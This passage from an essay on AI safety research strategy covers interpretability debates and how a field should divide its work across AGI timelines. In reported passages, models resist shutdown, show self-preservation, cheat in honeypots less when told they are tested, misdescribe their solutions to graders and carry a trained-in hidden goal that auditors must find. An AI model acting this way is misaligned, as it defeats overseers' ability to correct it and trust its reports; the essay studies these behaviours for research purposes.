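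*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment on openly available models. Suppressing the recognition of tests in one of them, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, barely changed the measured rate of self-preservation. Steering the model to be more suspicious reduced the rate from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent. Without steering, the model had shown signs of recognising a test in only 0.8 per cent of its answers, so there may have been little to suppress. The method therefore worked on a different model, but the experiment did not reproduce the finding that tests were hiding misbehaviour.

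### Gao's case for understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao expects AGI to look very different from current models and therefore wants knowledge that applies beyond them. Researchers who know why a method works have a better chance of predicting which changes will break it. Gao compares working without that understanding to fixing a program by switching settings on and off until the error goes away, with no idea when it will come back.

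In the shutdown experiment, clarifying the prompt always stopped Gemini from resisting shutdown, but the research organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. The DeepMind team could only speculate about the cause because it couldn't examine the internals of those models. Its explanation of Gemini's behaviour may have been correct and still been little help in predicting how another company's model would behave.

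Gao also disputes the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can propose a circuit, a set of components they think produces some behaviour. They can then test it by disabling the rest of the network, fixing every other component at its average activation. If the behaviour persists, the circuit was enough to produce it.

In 2022 researchers used a test of this kind to study how a small language model completes a sentence such as "After Ana and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" with "Ana". Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information from one word to another. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, and the researchers did not try to explain the layers of neurons that make up much of the rest of the network. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and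 neurons, under a slightly stricter test. A person can often understand one of these smaller circuits completely in a day.

The comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it is, because Gao's team trained new models designed to have few connections, while the earlier researchers had to explain a model that already existed. Gao acknowledges this but guesses that the approach can be extended to existing models. Every current technique still scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of understanding that Gao knows of.

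One commenter on the essay doubted that anyone could fully understand a large model, because it has absorbed far more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. The commenter still thought that many ambitious approaches were more likely than practical ones to work on very different systems. Some ambitious approaches are already in use. Gao counts Anthropic's circuit tracing as ambitious interpretability, and Anthropic used the attribution graphs it produces, among other tools, on Opus 4.6.

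### Too much of a good proxy

Gao's critics and supporters mostly agree about the danger of Goodhart's law. When people try hard enough to improve a measure, it stops tracking what they wanted to measure. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that detects lies only when a model openly admits its intention, with words like "I should lie now". It could score very well on a test full of such admissions and still miss a model that lies strategically.

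A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that one method in five would work on later models. Those methods each have an 80 per cent chance of passing today's test, and the rest each have a 20 per cent chance of passing because of some quirk in the test. If a method passes, the chance that it will work later rises from 20 to 50 per cent. If it fails, the chance drops to about 6 per cent, so the test is quite informative. But researchers usually try several versions of a method and keep the best. If each version has the same independent chance of passing, the results are as follows.

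| Versions tried | Chance that a method with no future passes | Chance that a method that passed will carry over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 49% | 34% |
| 10 | 89% | 22% |

After researchers have tried ten versions of a method against the same test, a pass is almost no evidence that the method will carry over to later models. A second, equally good test that nobody used while adjusting the method would restore most of the lost evidence. If the chosen version also passes that test, the chance that it will carry over rises to about 53 per cent.

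Tests of AI behaviour can go wrong in a similar way when models learn to recognise them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), the blogger peralice reported that Claude Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of a set of honeypots that reward cheating. The blogger then took one where it did cheat and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line had barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent.

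Fable 5.2 did exploit the flaws in a task where they were accidental rather than planted. In some honeypots it had also misdescribed its own solutions, so when automatic graders flagged it for cheating, the flags at first looked like mistakes. The blogger stresses that this work took a couple of days and is very tentative, but a developer who trusted the low honeypot scores would probably have been too optimistic.

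Anthropic's figures suggest that models' recognition of tests is becoming more important. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that an automated investigator judged this recognition to have shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. In the essay, cheema complains that Anthropic gives hardly any indication of how differently Mythos would have behaved if it had not recognised the tests. In its June report on Sonnet 5, Anthropic had described the effects on behaviour as modest so far.

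The researchers who worked on this problem in 2025 therefore chose a good proxy, in the sense that the problem grew as models improved. It does not follow that their solution will keep working as the problem grows.

### Breakthroughs without a plan

A reader commenting on the DeepMind essay objected to its whole style of reasoning, arguing that asking how a project will have impact steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. The reader's examples were Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them, and who would not have got far if they had only considered plans that would have an impact within ten years.

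Newton and Darwin were picked as examples in hindsight because they succeeded, and the historical studies of weapons and medicine reach very different conclusions about how much useful work begins without a practical aim. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small, deliberate improvements. But the objection is right that the two-week limit assumes promising ideas show some promise early.

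Suppose one research direction in ten is good. A researcher who gives each direction six months can try two in a year, and has a 19 per cent chance that at least one of them is good. A researcher who drops every direction that shows no promise within two weeks can try 26. Even if two weeks are enough to recognise only a tenth of the good directions, this researcher has a 23 per cent chance of finding one. Short trials find a good direction more often as long as the researcher can recognise more than about 8 per cent of the good ones within two weeks.

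That calculation treats all good directions as equally valuable. If most of the value lies in the few that look hopeless for months, as the critical reader believes, it is better to be patient. Nanda and colleagues admit that this might be true and that their own team disagrees about it. They accept that part of the field should follow its curiosity, and that some work, such as designing new kinds of network, needs longer trials. But they think too many interpretability researchers already work this way because they enjoy it.

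### Training AI to explain AI

Jacob Steinhardt, who ran the forecasting contest, proposed a third approach in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025). He thinks the pragmatic side pays too little attention to how networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones, and that the ambitious side's goal is very indirect and may be impossible. He would instead train AI assistants to interpret other models, using tasks they can only succeed at if they have learned something about those models' internal structure.

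His group's example is a predictive concept decoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and the decoder uses only that list to predict what the model will do. The encoder therefore has to put whatever matters for the prediction into the list, where a person can inspect it. The group trains the pair on a large amount of ordinary text and then trains it to answer questions about the model. More data and computation should make such an assistant better, and Steinhardt sees this as in the spirit of Sutton's bitter lesson.

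Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had some success with a related idea in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. One learns to describe the activations in ordinary language, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from the description. When Opus 4.6 was examined, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents did better with the descriptions than without them.

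The training explicitly rewards descriptions only for letting the second copy rebuild the numbers, not for being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative anyway, and they confirmed their main examples with other methods. Since the tool consists of copies of the model under study, people have to train a new one for each new model, but they can reuse the training method.

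### What if the neurons were readable all along?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed impossible to understand. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. On this view, researchers had to use a second model to separate these concepts before they could study the network.

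In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped produce the original evidence, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread it. Cammarata estimates that in one modern language model about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Many jobs that seem unrelated have a common origin. One neuron, for instance, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself" as well.

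In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. That figure and the essay's 90 per cent come from different models, tools and definitions, so the change in the neurons themselves is probably much smaller than the gap between the figures. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90 per cent depends on what counts as a single job.

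Other groups have reached compatible conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), including Steinhardt, found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model's computations takes about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program and a question about the Gospels, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

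These results are encouraging for Gao's side. If researchers can read neurons directly, complete understanding may be less remote than it seemed in 2025. The DeepMind team was disappointed largely with one family of tools, and a proxy task can fail because the tool is poor, even if the goal is achievable. Cammarata also spent many months looking at neurons and circuits before reaching these conclusions, and a strict two-week limit might have ended such a project.

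But Cammarata's account also gives a reason to doubt that understanding carries over from simple models to advanced ones. The belief in tangled neurons came partly from InceptionV1, an early image model. Cammarata traces the confusing neurons in its last layer to ordinary design flaws and weak tools. In that layer, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons became easy to interpret after the model was given design improvements that people had introduced for other reasons, with its size and training data unchanged. If Cammarata is right, the field spent years working around a conclusion that was mostly about an old model. This supports the DeepMind team's preference for studying modern systems, and its warning that findings from tiny models may reflect quirks that won't generalise.

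In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap also ran the kind of practical tests on neurons that the DeepMind team had asked for. They found that selected neurons were generally better than a keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. So neurons are already useful for some purposes, particularly when there are no labelled examples, but they have not replaced the simpler tools.

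A model can have readable neurons and still use too many of them for a person to read. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in one model, and its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. The group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word fragment to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per neuron, a person would need about four hours to go through a single word fragment in the smallest model and 79 hours in the largest.

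If the trend continues, people will need AI assistants to understand larger models even if every neuron has a clear meaning. That is an argument for Steinhardt's approach. All these studies used models with public weights, and testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to those companies' unpublished designs.

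### When present success is evidence about the future

A method that works today is more likely to work on later models if they keep whatever it depends on. Reading a model's reasoning, which solved the shutdown puzzle, only helps while models reason in words. Later models might reason in lists of numbers instead. Nanda and colleagues consider it extremely important to detect deception in such models, but they recommend waiting because they think too little is known about what the models will look like to study the problem productively yet. Steering needs access to a model's activations and a concept that corresponds to a fairly consistent pattern in them. Several generations of language models have met both conditions, and a moderately different successor probably would too.

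The task should also include the difficulty that people expect to face later. In one experiment that the DeepMind team admires, researchers at Anthropic trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Some of them could search the training data, which included a small share of obviously suspicious documents. Their success is good evidence that researchers can find hidden goals when such documents exist, but much weaker evidence that they could find a goal that a future model acquires without anyone having written about it.

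Researchers can check some of this now by taking a method developed on 2024 models and applying it, unchanged, to 2026 models. If the method needed a new fix for each model generation in between, it will probably need another for the next one. The comparison of Gemma models of different sizes is a similar check, and it revealed a problem that Goodfire's measurements on a single model could not have shown. Knowing why a method works helps researchers predict which changes will matter, as Gao argues, but the explanation also needs testing on newer models.

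Working for people with a real problem has an advantage here over working on a proxy task. If Bob's classifier sorts the hospital's ten thousand comments badly, the staff will notice, even if it scores well on a benchmark. A quirk of the test is therefore less likely to satisfy the staff than to raise the score.

But it would not show that anyone will need the classifier later. Bob's method might still work in 2030, when a general model can sort the comments without it. By contrast, models' ability to recognise tests became a bigger problem as they improved, so the people who learned to suppress it in 2025 had more use for that skill a year later.

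## Which timeline should a research field plan for?

Researchers who hope their methods will help with later models also have to guess how long they have before very advanced AI arrives. One person can plan for a single date, but a field with hundreds of people can prepare for several at once and has to decide how many people should prepare for each.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that it would be a mistake for most of a field's researchers to prepare only for the most likely arrival date of advanced AI. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives a 28 per cent chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all mental tasks during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029. He gives 35 per cent to the next term, 13 per cent to the one after that and 24 per cent to later dates. The next term is the most likely,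 but by these estimates anyone who prepared only for it would have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

### Probability times difference

The value of preparing for a particular timeline is its probability multiplied by the difference extra work would make if that timeline proved correct. Writers on AI strategy call this difference leverage.

Extra work usually makes less difference when other people have already done a lot. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models this for problems of unknown difficulty. If a problem might take ten years of work or ten thousand, each doubling of the total effort adds roughly the same chance of solving it. One more year of work is then worth half as much when the total is twice as large.

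Suppose a field must decide what its 100 researchers should do for the next three years. Very advanced AI might arrive in 3, 10 or 20 years, and each possibility calls for different work. The probabilities and amounts of other work in the table are invented. "Other work" includes whatever these 100 people do after the three years. The value of an extra year is the probability divided by the other work, multiplied by 10,000 to make it readable.

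| AI arrives in | Probability | Other work done by then | Value of the first extra year | Best use of 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 100 years | 25 | 86 |
| 10 years | 45% | 600 years | 7.5 | 14 |
| 20 years | 30% | 1,500 years | 2 | 0 |

Only 14 of the 100 people should prepare for the ten-year scenario, even though it is the most probable. The other 86 should prepare for the least probable scenario, in which AI arrives sooner, because so little other work will have been done by then. If more than 86 people prepared for that scenario, an extra year of work on it would be worth less than an extra year of work on the ten-year scenario.

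Despite the zero in the last row, the field can still work on the 20-year scenario later. If three years pass without very advanced AI, all 100 people can turn to the later dates, but nobody can prepare for a date after it has passed.

The division depends heavily on the probabilities. If the three-year scenario has a 10 per cent chance and the ten-year one 60 per cent, the numbers swap, and 86 people should prepare for the ten-year scenario.

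### The case for short timelines

Trevor Levin does a similar calculation in *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post on the blog of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Levin asks when people will make the most important decisions about AI, since some will come before AI reaches any given level and some after. He takes the starting shares from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, then assumes that the same work achieves three times as much before 2029 as it does from 2029 to 2036, and a third as much after 2036.

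| Period | Share of important decisions | Assumed effect of the same work | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Weighting moves the period before 2029 from last place to first. One reason to give this period more weight is that it is more neglected, since world leaders and many others will probably start working on the problem if there is more time. Another is that the near future is easier to foresee. Someone preparing for 2028 can make a good guess at which companies and countries will lead, which techniques they will use and who will be in government.

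Levin applies this to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make the person 40 per cent more effective until 2036 and make no difference after that. Without the weights, the person would miss 15 per cent of the important decisions while studying. The degree would then add 40 per cent of the 45 per cent that fall between graduation and 2036, or 18 per cent, so taking it is slightly better. With the weights, the loss is 44 per cent and the gain is 17 per cent, so taking it is worse.

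Levin admits that the weights could be totally wrong, since they are crudely adapted from a 2024 staff survey that asked a slightly different question. But they could be far off without changing the answer in this case, because the job is better than the degree as long as work before 2029 is more than 1.2 times as effective as later work. A more doubtful assumption is that the person achieves as much in the first year of an entry-level job as in the eighth. Few people do, and a beginner who would have little influence before 2029 gives up less by studying.

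A reader of Ord's essay adds that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines helps less if AI comes early. Without this carry-over, in the version of the example with only a 10 per cent chance of AI in three years, the first extra year of work is worth 10 units for either the three-year or the ten-year scenario. If half the value of early work carries over to later dates, that year is worth 16 units for the three-year scenario and 11 for the ten-year one.

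### A longer wait might lead to a better future

William MacAskill and Mia Taylor reach a more mixed conclusion in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research, setting aside how likely each one is.

| Full automation by the end of | What the world might look like | What suits this scenario |
|---|---|---|
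| 2027 | Much as it does today, with one of the current leading US companies in front | Detailed plans that use existing techniques, and investment in the current leading companies |
| 2035 | Still probably led by the US, but possibly by China, after a decade of wide AI use | Outreach to students, and support for candidates for state or junior national office |
| 2045 | Led by either country with about equal likelihood, and with AI deeply built into the economy | The same slow investments, and above all a strong AI safety community in China |

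MacAskill and Taylor accept that work on short timelines is more neglected and that AI is more likely to take control from humanity if it arrives soon. Their main addition is that preventing a takeover is only as valuable as the future that follows. If a small group then seizes power in a coup, preventing the AI takeover will have achieved much less than it could have.

To estimate the value of that future, each of them guessed four probabilities: that fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything, that no other catastrophe ruins civilisation, that enough people with good values have influence, and that these people manage to think clearly and bargain with others. Taylor's guesses multiply to 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and MacAskill's to 0.044 and 0.068. By these figures, the future is worth 29 or 54 per cent more if AI arrives in 2035. For 2045, both had lower values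 than for 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. (Taylor's four guesses for 2045 multiply to 0.16, although the published figure is 0.14.)

So someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should prefer the 2027 scenario only if they could lower the risk there by about 1.3 to 1.5 points. This correction is fairly small. In the original example with 100 researchers, it would raise the value of the first extra year spent on the ten-year scenario from 7.5 units to about 11, still far below 25.

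The estimates are also very uncertain. The two colleagues' estimates of how good the future is likely to be differ almost fivefold, and they write that on a different day they might easily have put 2027 ahead. Their general point is stronger than their numbers because it holds for any work whose value depends on other people solving other problems.

Forethought gives different advice to different people. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can work on takeover risk immediately should probably prepare for the shorter timelines. Funders should focus more on 2035, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should consider 2045, because humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover in that scenario, and their work would then matter.

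### Dividing the work

In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney also argues that people should specialise according to their position and career stage. Employees of leading AI developers and people in key government posts should focus on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on how likely each timeline is. Somebody who can influence a company's safety rules this month may have lost that chance by 2035. A 16-year-old can do little before 2029 but might be running a research group in 2045.

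This helps explain why both sides of the debate cite the growth of the field. MacAskill and Taylor put the past growth of effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, at 10 to 25 per cent a year. At those rates, the movement would be between two and six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. A student or an investor can expect to have more to contribute by then. But a year of work from experienced researchers, whose abilities won't grow nearly as fast, will matter less when so many others are helping.

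No one can count on funding to keep growing, either. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* estimated that the movement's funding grew by roughly 37 per cent a year from 2015 to 2021, and described the FTX Foundation as one of the crucial funders. The foundation's money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022.

People's views about the danger of AI can also affect which timeline they plan for. Delaney notes that someone who thinks things will probably go well may expect most of the remaining danger to come from unusually short timelines, and plan for those. Someone who expects disaster may think that only a long timeline leaves much chance of preventing it, and plan for that.

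Overall, Delaney thinks the reasons for acting on short timelines are somewhat stronger, and suggests planning for the date by which you give AI a 30 per cent chance of having arrived. For Kokotajlo that is early 2029. Ord uses a somewhat different threshold, AI capable of taking over the world. He gives it a one-in-five chance within five years and an even chance by 2038, so his date would be around 2033. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic, since in theory people should weigh the effects of their work at every possible date.

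Ord worries that people who expect AI to arrive soon give up slow projects too readily. He estimates that a book takes about five years from the first plan to any real influence, so by his own probabilities there is a 20 per cent chance that it would come too late. That leaves the book with 80 per cent of its expected value, so it is still worth writing if it would do at least a quarter more good than the best quick alternative, provided it came in time. Direct work is also more neglected now than it will be later, which can count against a five-year project. Allowing for this, Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time.

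In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord compares a field planning for AGI to a town near a volcano. Some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan now, but it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, and different people can do each. Ord thinks a field should make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible date, but that individuals needn't spread their own work across all of them.

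Whether the AI safety field should now move people towards work for earlier or later timelines depends on how its effort is already divided. Ord suspects that the field undervalues work that takes five years or more. Levin isn't sure that the current division is far from the one in his weighted table. Both views are only impressions until somebody analyses how much effort goes to each timeline, which Delaney thinks would be interesting.

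### When to build a field and when to do the research

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked which kinds of work people should do first. Very advanced AI seemed further away then, and he cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040.

Ord argues for leaving research until late because people are nearsighted about the future. Someone who spends a decade on a distant risk may find that it was the wrong risk or the wrong approach, that others would have done the work anyway, or that later tools make the work easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. The research that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began in 2017 was largely unsuccessful, which fits his argument, but it is only one case.

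Other work is worth more if people do it early. A field heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if somebody notices soon. A person who learns a skill early has longer to use it, and Ord thought an hour spent on recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has many steps that must be done in order. Ord was least certain about this last reason, because the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most.

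Ord therefore recommended that people spend the next decade mainly on building the field and setting its direction, and do more research on particular risks after that. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was real or win the subject academic respect. When Ord met the political scientist Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners. That decade is over, so by Ord's reasoning more of the effort should now go to research on particular risks, especially for anyone with a short timeline.

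Cotton-Barratt thought that Ord's advice needed a correction even in 2015. Human-level AI might come much sooner than expected, and only people already working on the problem could then do anything about it. He compared safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from then ("later"). With *p* for the probability of each case, *n* for how well aimed today's work is and *r* for all the work that people will eventually do, the value of work for "soon" relative to "later" is

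(*p*soon / *p*later) × (*n*soon / *n*later) × (*r*later / *r*soon).

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed each ratio. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these guesses, work for the "soon" case was worth over three times as much as work for the "later" case, even though the "later" case was more than four times as likely.

The formula leaves out recruitment. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which all work attracts more work, so that a 1 per cent increase in the work done so far remains a 1 per cent increase for ever. The result then depends on the probabilities and on how much work already exists on each case. The median guess was that three times as much existed for "later", and 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work for "later" was worth about one and a half times as much as work for the early case. He expected the truth to lie between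 the two results, and concluded that early scenarios might well be getting too little attention.

The guesses varied so much that the medians are a weak guide. Multiplying the lowest guesses for the formula's three ratios gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt's broader conclusion has held up better than any of the numbers. In 2015, "soon" meant before 2035. That seemed unlikely at the time, but MacAskill and Taylor now use it as their middle scenario.

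Cotton-Barratt thought fear of looking foolish would discourage people from spending years on an early scenario that would probably never happen. Ord now sees the same fear discouraging long projects, because people would feel like a "chump" if AI made the work obsolete.

### Is the date worth arguing about?

Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, doubted that better estimates would change much. In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022), he recalls that between 2020 and 2022 he and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images. They were right, but being right didn't help them prepare very much. They still had to study each new system's risks, and he thinks nobody could have anticipated some of them. They also had to win over people who had ignored the forecasts.

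Brundage agrees that people should act differently if very advanced AI is one year away than if it is a hundred years away. Within a more reasonable range of timelines, he thinks they should mostly do the same things, such as assessing the risks of current systems, getting serious regulation started and bringing capable people into government. The different choices of OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give his view some support, since they responded to much the same fear with nearly opposite plans.

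In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, describes people who give up a project that might not have its full effect until 2029, spend months looking for a quicker one and end up with something worse. She thinks that people whose plans change with every new forecast probably need sturdier plans. Her own plan is to campaign for an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced models, which she considers right on almost any timeline. One reader replied that more precise estimates would be very useful, and that forecasting work had already persuaded people in governments to take the subject seriously.

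In the example with 100 researchers, moving 15 percentage points of probability from one date to another reassigned 72 people. How far this supports debating the dates depends on the example's assumption that work for one date is useless for the others, which Brundage denies. He is probably right about testing current models for dangerous behaviour, which is worth doing whether very advanced AI arrives in 2029 or 2045. He is less convincing about recruiting high-school students or taking a two-year degree, because their value depends on how much time is left. Slow theoretical research may fall in between, if later AI systems can continue from unfinished work, as *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* proposes.

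Work for today's users depends even less on these dates. Bob needs to know when a general model will be able to sort the hospital's comments as well as his classifier does, but not when AI will match top experts at everything.

### Present AI and future AI

Many researchers would devote none of the field's effort to far-off AI. In 2016 Kate Crawford of Microsoft wrote in the New York Times that worrying about superhuman machines was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", such as racial bias in software used by courts. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

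In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute calls the two camps presentists and futurists and argues that they are divided over the wrong question. He would rather separate people who develop AI to benefit society from those who develop it for its intellectual interest. Most of those arguing about present and future harms would then be on the same side. Curiosity-driven researchers, whom Zhong was happy to leave alone, would be on the other side, and Baum wants to persuade more of them to care about the consequences of their work.

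Baum suggests three things that presentists and futurists could do together. They could make it normal for AI researchers to consider the effects of their work on society. They could do technical research that applies to both present and future systems. People in both camps praised his example, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues on preventing AI accidents. And they could create institutions and train officials for today's AI policy, both of which would still be useful when AI is more advanced.

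In practice, Baum would often start with present AI, because far more researchers and politicians care about it than about future AI. He hopes that people who get used to considering the effects of a medical program or a self-driving car will go on to consider those of later systems, and that the habit will last. This gives even a convinced futurist a reason to support some present-driven research. But he bases this hope largely on a comparison with lasting social norms, such as those against slavery, and has no data on whether AI researchers' interests develop this way.

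His proposals also cover only work that both camps want, so they don't help a department with one open position choose between hiring someone to build tools for hospitals and someone to study deception in models that don't exist yet.

In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), Baum looked for more common ground in the period between systems with a clear path to being built and AI with human-level general intelligence. For example, weapons that choose their own targets could not yet reliably tell soldiers from civilians, but medium-term AI might. That gives people who worry about war today a reason to look ahead. Futurists have a reason to care about the medium term because people will design human-level AI during it. Baum conceded that the medium term might instead be a "dead zone", too uncertain for presentists and too unimportant for futurists.

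How long this medium term lasts depends on the timeline. If Ord's median of 2038 is about right, the two camps may have a decade of shared problems to work on. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, there will hardly be a medium term, and presentists will soon be studying the same systems as futurists.
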